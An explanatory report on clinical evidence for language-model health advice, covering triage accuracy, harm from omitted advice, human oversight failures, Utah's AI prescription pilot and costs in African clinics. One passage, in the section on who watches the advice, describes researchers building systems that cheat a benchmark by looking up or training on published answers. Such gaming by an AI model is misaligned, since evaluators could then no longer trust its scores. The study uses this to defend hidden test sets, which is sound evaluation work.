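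| How the case was put, and how the model had to answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original test, answer by letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 21% |

The last two rows use identical messages. When the models answered in their own words, they typically advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if a reading was high or a symptom returned. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges and rated this advice C, so it counted as a failure. A doctor who checked two of these free-text answers considered both safe and C the right level. When the six models had to give a letter, they mostly chose D. In a separate set of cases the researchers wrote, the format had the opposite effect. Three models almost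 never chose the emergency department for an asthma attack when they had to give a letter, but recommended it every time in free text.

So the study doesn't establish that consumer chatbots miss half of all emergencies, but the reanalysis doesn't show that they are safe either. The six models recommended the wrong level of urgency in roughly a fifth of the 60 cases, whatever the format, and ChatGPT Health did about as well, getting 80% right. Mount Sinai also reports a failure unrelated to letters. ChatGPT Health is meant to show a crisis line to people at risk of suicide, but the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

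Advice that depends on a further fact can be medically sound and still confuse people. Of the free-text answers, 60% made the next step depend on something the model didn't know, but only 37% asked the patient a direct question. In a May 2026 example from *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT-5.5 responded to a vague complaint with self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The participants in Oxford had trouble choosing even among two or three suggestions. *CARE-Bench* suggests that a few well-chosen questions and a brief safety warning may be a better response to a vague complaint.

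### AMIE and real patients in Boston

Google's AMIE works in this way. In the Boston study, where it interviewed 100 patients before their urgent-care appointments, it led each conversation through five stages:

1. It asks who the patient is and what is wrong.
2. It takes a history, choosing each question according to the diseases it is considering and the facts it still lacks.
3. It summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
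4. It presents possible diagnoses, described as matters to discuss with the doctor.
5. It answers the patient's remaining questions.

A doctor watched every conversation live through screen sharing and had to step in if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if AMIE's advice could do harm. No conversation met these conditions, but supervisors did add something in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. Although none of the 100 conversations was stopped, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3.6%, which would affect many people if millions used the system.

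AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each case. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases, among the first three in 75%, and first in 56%. Doctors can narrow down a list of seven by examining the patient and ordering tests, but a patient alone at home would have to pick one without that help.

The 90% may also be somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues analysed, the final diagnosis was the clinician's judgement, unconfirmed by any test. AMIE did slightly better in these cases than in the others. The clinicians had usually read AMIE's list before the appointment, and it may have influenced their diagnoses.

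This was a single-arm study: every patient used AMIE, so there was no comparison group. Such a study can show that patients will complete the interview, that clinicians find it useful and that serious problems are uncommon. Where clinicians had read the transcript and filled in a survey, they found it helpful in 75% of cases. The study can't show whether patients were diagnosed sooner or recovered better than they would have without AMIE.

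The patients were also a more favourable group than people who open a chatbot at home, who haven't been screened. All of them spoke English and already belonged to the clinic. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Even so, the chat showed that two patients wanted help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although their appointments were for something else.

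### A chatbot designed with its users

P&P Care is a Chinese primary care chatbot for people with much less access to doctors. Li, Li and colleagues built it on GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with help from 36 patients, carers and community health workers (*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, 2026). Like AMIE, it asks users questions before suggesting one to three possible diagnoses.

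Users found problems that a test on written cases would miss. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* reports that one older woman feared not knowing how to begin more than she feared a wrong answer, so the team made a short video on starting a conversation. In a pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking over typing. In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, poor internet connections kept six of ten people from finishing a consultation. The team then reduced the chatbot's data use and made some functions work offline.

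The randomised trial had 2,113 participants in 11 provinces, 59% of them in rural areas. Both groups used the chatbot, and the only difference was that one could first watch videos of up to 30 seconds on how to use it. Assessors who didn't know who had seen the videos read the conversations and rated how well people understood their health needs. The group with the videos scored 2.95 out of 5 and the other 2.34.

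The trial is therefore evidence for the videos rather than for the chatbot. A little preparation helped people have a better conversation, which matters because participants in Oxford often left out important facts. But the assessors judged understanding from transcripts, and people who had seen the videos had longer conversations, which may have raised their scores. Nobody measured whether participants went to the right clinic or got better.

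The two groups rated their own understanding of their health needs almost the same, at about 3.7 to 3.8, so these ratings alone would not have shown the effect. Both scores were well above those the assessors gave. The videos also helped rural participants less than urban ones, although the chatbot was meant for places with few doctors.

Li and colleagues wanted to include a group that received ordinary care, but doctors were scarce and didn't want their work recorded. They instead compared the chatbot's conversations with 110 recordings from clinics. For diagnosis, the chatbot scored 4.13 with people who had seen the videos, and the clinicians scored 2.86. This comparison is weak because the chatbot and the clinicians saw different patients, and the assessors judged only the dialogue. In 39% of the recordings, the clinician also examined the patient (by listening to the chest, for example),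 which the chatbot couldn't do.

The researchers also report that all of the chatbot's responses were safe and free of invented facts. A perfect score across more than 21,000 turns of conversation is hard to believe, and the checks may have been too lenient.

### Who leads the conversation

A related Chinese trial did include a group without the chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 people at two hospitals to see a specialist with or without first using PreA, a chatbot that took a history and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, and their consultations took 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who didn't use it. After allowing for the time to read the report, this saved specialists about one minute per patient. People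 who used the chatbot alone did as well as those who had help from staff, even though 15% of all participants had no more than a primary education.

PreA saved time and made communication easier, but the researchers found no detectable change in what doctors wrote about diagnosis, tests or treatment. The study provides good evidence that ordinary patients can answer a model's questions, but no evidence that their care improves.

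The systems differ mainly in who has to know which facts matter, and in who acts on the answer.

| System | Who leads the conversation | Who acts on the advice | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in Oxford | The user | The user | People playing a patient |
| ChatGPT Health test | Nobody, since the tool got one message and could not ask questions | Nobody | No people, only written cases |
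| AMIE in Boston | The model | The patient's clinician | Real patients |
| PreA | The model | A specialist | Real patients |
| P&P Care | The model, after a lesson for some users | Nobody without a clinician's approval | Community residents |

The systems that lead the conversation have had better results, and there is good reason to think that leading helps, because patients often don't know that how quickly a headache came on matters but can usually answer when asked. The comparison can't prove this, though, since AMIE and PreA also had a clinician to interpret their suggestions. A direct test would be fairly easy because the Oxford researchers' ten scenarios are public. Half the participants could talk to a current model as it normally behaves, and the other half to the same model instructed to take a full history first.

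A model that asked better questions would mainly reduce the first drop in the Oxford results, where the model lacked facts. It would do less about the second, where people were given the right suggestion but didn't use it. Giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities could help with that, but if the recommendation is wrong, the user has no alternative to consider.

### When no doctor follows

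Patients who used AMIE or PreA then saw a doctor, and Li and colleagues told their participants not to manage a disease on the chatbot's advice without a clinician. The studies with real patients therefore provide little evidence about people who have only a chatbot, as is the case for many who now die without care.

Such a person would often get a weaker answer because they have fewer facts to give. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models' free-text answers were right in 85% of cases with measurements, such as a blood test or oxygen level, and in 73% of cases with symptoms alone. Without measurements, the answers were also more likely to underestimate the danger. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models' advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. That is sensible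 advice in a city, but a family with no meter and a day's journey to the nearest hospital must either make the journey or ignore the warning.

False alarms also burden such families more. In an invented example, 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 30 of them need a hospital. The chatbot sends 25 of those 30, but also 194 (20%) of the other 970, so only about one in nine of the people sent needs to go. If a nurse spoke to everyone by phone first and prevented three quarters of the unnecessary journeys, about one in three of the remaining journeys would be necessary. Without the nurse, people may learn to ignore the chatbot's advice, including the 25 who do need a hospital.

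People in these places also have much worse alternatives to a chatbot. Participants in Oxford had a good public website, and patients in Boston had a doctor within five days. In rural Bihar, no practitioner gave the correct treatment to the father who came about his son's diarrhoea. Even a chatbot far less reliable than a doctor would have been more useful than any of them if it had told him to buy oral rehydration salts and described the signs of dehydration that mean a child needs a clinic.

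That makes unsupervised advice most promising for illnesses that a family can recognise and treat safely with something from a local shop, and least promising where the right action depends on an examination, as when a child with a swollen belly may need surgery. A trial could test this by giving a chatbot to some villages and not others, then counting how many sick children got the salts, how many reached a hospital in time and how many died.

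## What harm can the advice do, and do human checks catch it?

A chatbot that advises a mother about her child's diarrhoea can do harm by recommending a dangerous drug or by failing to mention the signs of dehydration that mean the child needs a clinic. A careful reader may catch the dangerous recommendation, but can catch the omission only by knowing what the advice should have included. Readers who know that have less need to ask the chatbot.

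### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *First, do NOHARM*. They chose 100 questions about real patients that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties. Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, and doctors reduced these to 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option on a nine-point scale that combined whether the benefits outweigh the harms with how severe the harm could be.

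For a patient with a simple urinary infection, a good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A plan can err by including wrong advice, such as an opioid painkiller, or by leaving out needed advice, such as the antibiotic. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

Of 31 models, the worst made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases and the best in about 9%. Missing advice accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors. In a revised version from mid-2026, the worst system's rate was 24.6% and the best's was 2.9%, and missing advice made up more than 80% of severe errors. The two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. The newer scoring seems to be stricter about missing advice, since a program that only reassured the patient would have made a severe error in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the revised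 one. If so, the best systems have improved by more than the fall from 9% to 2.9% suggests.

In one case that shows the change, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted her next dose two weeks later. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the safest models in the first version, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The newer GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, involving her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergist.

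Wu and colleagues warn that these percentages don't predict how many real patients would be harmed. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so a model should make fewer severe errors on coughs and sore throats. But models proposed the options, so the list may lack an important action.

A model that recommends little can look cautious and still be unsafe. In the first version, the safest models made a moderate number of recommendations. Instructions that encouraged fuller answers made GPT-5, which tended to recommend little, safer, but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, less safe. This makes it hard to decide how much advice a tool should give in a busy clinic. The officers in Nairobi ignored alerts when there were too many, but a tool that keeps its advice short is more likely to leave out something important.

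### How do doctors compare?

Doctors make the same kinds of error. For the first version, ten American specialists in internal medicine worked through 30 of the cases with search engines and medical references but no AI. On safety, the best model scored 9.7 points higher than the doctors, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The difference between good and poor models was therefore larger than the difference between the best model and the doctors.

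The revised version includes a randomised study of 101 American doctors. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. AI help improved their plans, but the plans left out much of the AI's good advice and still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The doctors who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more didn't do better.

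Wu and colleagues also calculated how the doctors would have scored if they had kept their own plans and added everything the model recommended. This combination beat the model alone, so the doctors had thought of useful things the model missed. Their check was worth having, but they were too selective about which recommendations they accepted, mostly to the patient's disadvantage. A less trained health worker would have less to add and might gain even more from accepting the model's suggestions.

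### What ended up in the records in Nairobi

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* provides the best evidence on harm in African clinics. It reviewed Penda's earlier tool, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Penda recruited 30 Kenyan doctors through a job advertisement to assess 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, the doctors compared the officer's notes from before the advice with the advice and the final record.

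| What the reviewers found | Visits | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| A safety problem in the officer's first notes | 547 | 37% |
| Potentially harmful advice from the model | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice reflected in the final record, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes removed fully | 67 | 4.6% |
| Risk in the first notes removed partly | 51 | 3.5% |
| Officer kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 | 25% |

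According to the abstract, the tool fully removed the risk in 8.0% of visits, but the detailed results show that this figure includes visits where it removed only part of the risk. It fully removed the risk as often as harmful advice ended up in the record, so the balance is less favourable than the abstract suggests, although the counts don't show whether the risks removed were more serious than those added. The reviewers rated 37 of the 115 pieces of harmful advice as major concerns. A follow-up found that none of the 115 had led to a bad outcome for the patient.

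The most common problem in the harmful advice was unsuitable drugs, followed by failure to mention a possible critical diagnosis. Less often, in 3.4% of visits, the model made something up or misread the notes. For example, it took "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision.

Most worryingly, officers took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. The 22% seems to include some risky plans for which the model had offered no useful advice. Without them it would be about 25%, still far below 58%.

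Officers may appear to prefer harmful advice only because they tend to leave their notes unchanged, as they did in 62% of visits. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "follows" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. To show whether officers are drawn to bad advice, the researchers would need to report how often harmful advice that required a change was followed, which they don't.

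Either way, the human check failed more often than it worked on the advice that needed it. The tool's approval may also do harm, since an officer with doubts about a prescription may then stop worrying about it.

Doctors judged about 4% of the red alerts from Penda's newer version unsafe or inappropriate, and Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse event in the randomised trial to that version. This suggests that frequent harm is unlikely, but a trial with 31 deaths and admissions could not rule out rare harm.

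### Do doctors notice deliberate errors?

The Pakistani trial randomly assigned doctors to see ChatGPT's suggestions with or without planted errors, so it can show how bad advice affects diagnoses, whereas a review of records can't show what an officer would have done without the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the 22 doctors given sound advice put the right disease first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the 22 doctors whose advice was wrong in three of the six cases. The doctors didn't have to consult the advice, and all of them could use other sources.

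The average for the second group conceals the effect of the bad advice, because half of its cases came with good advice. If those doctors did as well as the others on the sound cases, they must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors:

(90.5% + 61.7%) ÷ 2 = 76.1%

In this rough estimate, wrong advice led doctors to miss a diagnosis they would otherwise have got right in almost three of every ten cases. The estimate also implies that doctors often resisted wrong advice, but these were qualified doctors who had taken a 20-hour course and had about 12 minutes per case. A clinical officer has less training and often less time.

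A good tool would also be wrong much less often than half the time, and rare errors may be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues argue that people who are used to accurate advice stop checking it, so when a model becomes more accurate, each remaining mistake can be more likely to reach patients. The total harm could still fall. If a model's error rate drops from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that people miss rises from 30% to 60%, the share of patients affected falls from 3% to 1.2%.

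The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given advice that was half wrong did worse than they would have on their own. The doctors who saw planted errors in this trial scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for doctors without AI in the same team's earlier trial. These were different groups of doctors, but it's possible that even unreliable advice helped overall.

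### Can health workers lose their skill?

Regular use of AI might also weaken the human check over time. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used there marks suspicious spots in the video, so it is a very different tool from a language model.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. The doctors were experienced, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. In examinations done without AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports. This is a drop of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result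 surprised him and that over-reliance on AI probably contributed to the drop.

The study was observational. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed at the centres during those months. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' study of the same kind of software, describes the study's findings as a reassuring signal.

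For a health worker in a poor country, too, AI advice could either weaken skills or build them. Spotting a growth on a screen takes constant attention, and a doctor may become less attentive when software also flags growths. Advice on a care plan comes with a reason, which the health worker can learn from. The officers in Nairobi may have learned from AI Consult's alerts, but many of them had already practised without it. Nobody yet knows what happens to a trainee who has a model's advice from the first day and never has to work out a diagnosis alone. Testing health workers once a year on a few cases without the tool would be a cheap way to find out.

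### One error in every clinic

A model with a blind spot repeats the same mistake wherever people use it, whereas a clinician repeats it only with his or her own patients. In a small example from the Kenyan safety review, the model flagged an oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, which lies about 1,800 metres above sea level. Without a correction, every clinic at that altitude could get the same false alarm.

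At Penda's clinics alone, officers used the tool in 36,670 visits during the three months of the review. If the reviewed sample represents all these visits, about 1,700 final records contained harmful advice and about 2,900 had some risk removed. These estimates are rough because the reviewers examined only the longest of the four types of advice officers could request.

An update can also introduce a new error everywhere on the same day. Here is an invented example:

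- A thousand clinics each see 50 patients a day, and one patient in 1,000 has a particular dangerous condition. That makes 50 such patients a day.
- Health workers on their own treat 10% of these patients wrongly, or 5 a day.
- After an update, the model gives wrong advice about the condition. Health workers who would have been right follow it half the time, which adds 22.5 wrongly treated patients a day.
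- Once someone notices and corrects the model, its advice halves the original error, which spares 2.5 patients a day.

| Days until someone notices | Extra patients treated wrongly | Days of good advice needed to make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9 |
| 30 | 675 | 270 |
| 180 | 4,050 | 1,620 |

Each clinic would see only one or two patients with the condition in a month, so no clinic would notice a pattern. Someone reading the advice sent to all the clinics would have 50 relevant cases on the first day. The speed of detection therefore depends on whether anybody collects and reads the advice centrally.

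The same connection also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a health ministry discovers a common mistake among thousands of health workers, it has to retrain them, and some won't change. Adding a line about altitude to the model's standing instructions could correct its advice in every clinic the same afternoon.

A second opinion from the same model gives less protection, because the model may repeat its own error. Wu and colleagues had models review and revise one another's plans. In the first version of the paper, the best teams of three scored 8.0 points higher for safety than the best single models, and teams that mixed models from different companies tended to do better. In the revised version of the paper, review by a different model beat self-review by 2.6 points. Different models therefore seem to make partly different errors. A second model is affordable at a few cents a check,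 but the extra wait may be too long while a patient is in the room.

### Who watches the advice?

Decision support relies on the health worker to catch the model's mistakes, and the studies in Nairobi, Kano and Pakistan show how demanding that is. It would be unfair to blame a health worker for missing an error that the developer, who can see thousands of similar visits, was much better placed to find.

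The safety review says the legal status of language models in health care is unsettled. It reports that the World Health Organization wants safeguards such as local evaluation under real conditions before large-scale use. The review also recommends continuous monitoring afterwards, much as side effects are tracked once a new drug is on sale, because companies often update their models and performance can drift. But it says developers and clinics are unlikely to take on this work unless a regulator requires it.

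Reports from staff won't be enough to catch errors, because the health workers in Kano rarely reported the ones they noticed. A ministry could have doctors review a random sample of visits, and it could test each model update on a fixed set of local cases before accepting it.

Those cases would have to stay secret. Wu and colleagues published 30% of theirs and held back the rest, then built two systems to cheat on the test. One could look up the published answers, and the other had trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. None of the real models showed this pattern, but a developer whose contract depended on a public test would have a strong reason to train its model for that test.

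### Utah lets AI renew prescriptions

In January 2026, the American state of Utah went further than decision support and began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

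State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Under a programme that lets officials waive laws for promising technology, Utah agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Avoiding regulatory penalties doesn't by itself settle who would compensate a patient harmed by a renewal.

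Doctors were to review the pilot system's decisions for the first 250 patients. In early July they were still reviewing every renewal, although the company expected to end these reviews soon. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that the programme's five-member oversight board consists of AI specialists and has no doctors. The head of the state's medical licensing board said that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 members of the licensing board asked the state to halt the pilot, citing side effects and drug interactions.

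Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewal and the doctor disagreed. Some of those doctors may have been too cautious, but full automation would remove the check that caught these cases. The evidence for removing it comes from a small sample that the company's own doctors reviewed. The state has begun an independent review.

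Renewing a prescription is one of the easier tasks to hand over to AI, because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The remaining danger comes mostly from missing information, such as a new medicine the patient forgets to mention. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should be required to have access to the patient's medical record from an ordinary clinic.

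### Acting alone on a new illness

Deciding what to do about a new complaint is much harder. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models aren't yet safe for this without a clinician, mainly because they don't seek the facts a patient leaves out. The lead author and several co-authors work for the company Atman Labs.

Their argument starts from the unequal cost of the two possible errors. Suppose that missing a bleed in the brain is as bad as sending 200 people to hospital needlessly. Then a model should send anyone whose risk of a bleed is above:

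1 ÷ (1 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

A patient whose headache has a 2% risk of a dangerous cause probably has a migraine. A model that names the most likely disease in such cases will be right 98 times in 100, but it should still send the patient to hospital. Without information on how suddenly the headache began, the model can't distinguish a 2% risk from a far higher one.

Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the models had only a fifth of the relevant information, they flagged that it was too early to decide in 13.8% of cases, compared with 5.2% when they had all of it. They also didn't consider a wider range of diseases with less information. A doctor with so few facts would usually ask more questions or treat the patient as a possible emergency.

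One possible safeguard is to let a model act only when its confidence is high and pass the other patients to a clinician. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system that tested such a threshold. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 visits that passed the threshold, and in 87.0% of those that didn't. The threshold also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that were unrelated to the correct one. So confidence is a useful signal, at least for patients like those the study selected, who had a single, fairly clear problem. But when facts about a patient are missing, the threshold protects the patient only if the model's confidence falls, and in the headache test it mostly didn't.

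### Compared with what?

Advocates rightly reply that patients already come to harm without the tool. In the Kenyan safety review, 9% of officers' first notes carried a severe or life-threatening risk, while 2.5% of the model's responses raised a major safety concern. The comparison isn't fair, because the model could build on the officer's work and the officer may not have finished writing, but the 9% figure does show that a clinic without the tool is far from safe.

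Wu and colleagues make the same point with their program that only reassures patients. It put more patients at risk of severe harm than any model did. However, the two weakest models in the first version made more severe errors than the program, about 40 each compared with 29. Doing nothing is also a poor stand-in for current care in Nairobi, where an officer examines the patient. It is a better stand-in for care in a village with no clinic, so the case for accepting an imperfect model is stronger there.

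Delay can also harm patients if the tool works. The Kenyan trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult. At that rate, a year without it would mean about 1,800 more failures among Penda's patients, though the true number could be zero. Most of these failures would be repeat visits rather than deaths. Waiting for near-certainty about safety would be much harder to defend for a tool that might prevent many deaths.

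But most of the safeguards don't require much delay. A health service can introduce a tool in a randomly chosen half of its clinics, have doctors read a sample of the advice each week, and keep the previous version ready in case an update goes wrong. The other clinics would get the tool a few months later, after doctors had had a chance to find its worst errors.

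## Who would get access, and what else must a clinic have?

The model is one of the cheapest things a clinic needs for AI advice. Agweyu and colleagues found that it cost about four cents per patient in the Kenyan trial, so a clinic with 15,000 visits a year would pay about $600. Patients treated without the tool in the trial spent an average of $3.85 on antibiotics, which would be almost $58,000 a year at the same clinic.

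The four cents cover only the fee for the model. Penda already had computers, electricity, an internet connection and electronic records for the model to read. Many primary care clinics in poorer countries still rely on paper or on several disconnected programs, according to *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*. They would need most of this equipment before they could use a tool like AI Consult. Someone would also have to train the staff, repair the computers and review the advice. Agweyu and colleagues did not calculate the total cost, and nobody appears to have published a full budget for a clinic that starts with paper.

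If a clinic had a doctor check one visit in every 100, it would pay about $1,400 a year, more than twice the fee for the model. This estimate uses the $9.17 that researchers in Rwanda paid doctors to assess one answer. Equipment costs far more. allAfrica's *Rwanda Among African Countries to Benefit From $135m Health Investment* (2026) reports that a foundation will give Rwanda $15 million to supply 170 health facilities with medicines, equipment and technology for mothers and newborns, or about $88,000 per facility. The money is for district and teaching hospitals, so a small clinic would need less, but even a tenth of the amount per facility would cover more than 14 years of model fees.

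Savings on antibiotics might cover part of this cost. If the tool saves 15 cents per patient, that would come to $2,250 a year, enough to pay for the model and the doctor's checks. But where patients buy their own medicines, they keep the saving while the clinic pays for the tool. A clinic that sells antibiotics would also lose income.

### What cheaper models would change

If the price of the model fell by 90%, this clinic would save $540 a year, less than 1% of what its patients spend on antibiotics. That saving is unlikely to determine whether the clinic can afford the tool. The clinic might do better to keep spending $600 a year and get a stronger model, or a second one to check the first.

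Gates also wants a free adviser for the whole population, and price matters more for that. In the Rwandan study, an answer in Kinyarwanda cost 0.44 cents. If each of Rwanda's roughly 14 million people had ten conversations a year with five answers each, the total would be about $3 million a year. A 90% fall in price would cut that to about $300,000, though people would still need a phone and a connection.

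A clinic with a good internet connection can already use much the same models as a rich hospital, but not always on the same terms. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians is free to verified medical professionals in the United States, so a clinical officer in Nairobi doesn't qualify. The difference in model quality is probably greatest between clinics with and without a connection, because those without one can run only small models.

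### Horizon 1000

The best-known programme to bring language models to African clinics is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That is $50,000 per clinic. Three years of model fees at the Kenyan rate would use less than 4% of that, leaving most of it for other needs.

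*Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the programme will start in Rwanda and later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, wants tools to support the country's community health workers. Malaria accounts for about 70% of the cases they handle, and the government hopes AI will help them diagnose it and predict where it will spread. It also wants to forecast demand for medicines so that clinics don't run out.

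*Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) describes Gates's broader plan. A patient would talk to a free AI application in their own language before going to the clinic. The clinician would get a summary, software would transcribe the visit, and the patient could ask the application questions afterwards.

Of these tasks, taking the patient's history in advance has some of the best evidence. In the Chinese trial of PreA, it saved specialists about a minute per patient. Forecasting demand for medicines may do more good than advice on diagnosing malaria. A rapid test can diagnose most malaria, so a health worker who has tests and drugs seldom needs a model's advice, and one who has neither can't do much with it. A model could help more with feverish patients whose test is negative.

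The programme appears to have published no results by early December 2026. Particle.news' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Launch $50 Million Horizon1000* reports that Rwanda would begin by testing tools in more than 50 clinics, about 5% of the target. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described the use of AI in the 1,000 clinics as a plan. Pollard's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said in September that the pilot would soon include other African countries. The foundation also announced then that it would spend $1 billion on AI over two years, with about $400 million for health care and $100 million for data in neglected languages.

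OpenAI says it will judge Horizon 1000 by what improves care, but the only numerical target in its announcement is the number of clinics. If 1,000 clinics with 15,000 visits a year each joined in random order, researchers could compare millions of visits with and without the tool. That might be enough to detect a change in deaths and hospital admissions, which the Kenyan trial was too small to settle. The announcement doesn't mention such a trial.

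Rwanda is also an unusually favourable place to start, since about 97% of its people have internet access, according to Cullinan. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, warned at the launch that many African clinics have no internet and some have no power. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, adds that earlier technology projects in poorer countries struggled when their initial funding ran out. If Horizon 1000 chooses clinics that already have power and internet access, it will reach its target sooner but leave out many of the clinics with the least help.

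### Advice without a connection

*Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Soroti University in Uganda that runs entirely on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory. The health worker enters the patient's age group, sex and symptoms, and how long the symptoms have lasted. The system returns a ranked list of possible diseases and can then suggest tests, warning signs and further questions.

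The team took a small model, Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 27,000 examples, most of them about diseases common in East Africa. They then shrank it by storing its 3.09 billion weights less precisely:

file size in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The model takes up 6.2 GB at 16 bits per weight. At about 5 bits, it takes up 1.9 GB, which leaves plenty of memory for the laptop's other tasks.

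Speed is a problem. Each step takes the tool 40 to 60 seconds, while AI Consult answers in under three seconds. A clinical officer in Soroti may see 80 to 120 patients a day, with less than five minutes for each. Asking the tool for diagnoses, tests and warning signs would take about half the visit, so the officer would probably use it only for difficult cases.

Aletheia put the right disease first in eight of ten test cases, but with so few cases its true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The cases also came from the same templates as most of the training examples, so real patients will probably be harder to diagnose. One sensible precaution is a filter, written in ordinary code, that blocks questions about drug doses before they reach the model. The health worker must then look up the dose elsewhere, but that is safer than relying on a small model for a newborn's dose.

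*Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how much less accurate local models are. It tested models on 207 written radiology cases, each with the patient's history, the scan findings and a list of possible diagnoses to choose from.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.8% | Google's servers |
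| GPT-5.1 | 89.4% | OpenAI's servers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.5% | Local computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.1% | Local computer with an 80 GB graphics processor |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.7% | Local computer with a 16 GB graphics processor |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76.3% | Local computer |

Qwen3.5 9B, the smallest model in the test, was wrong almost three times as often as Gemini. It still has about three times as many weights as Aletheia's model. It would barely fit on the Ugandan laptop and would probably take two or three minutes per step. Further training on diagnostic cases raised gpt-oss-20b's score to 86.5%, about halfway to Gemini's, but a clinic would still need the graphics processor to run it.

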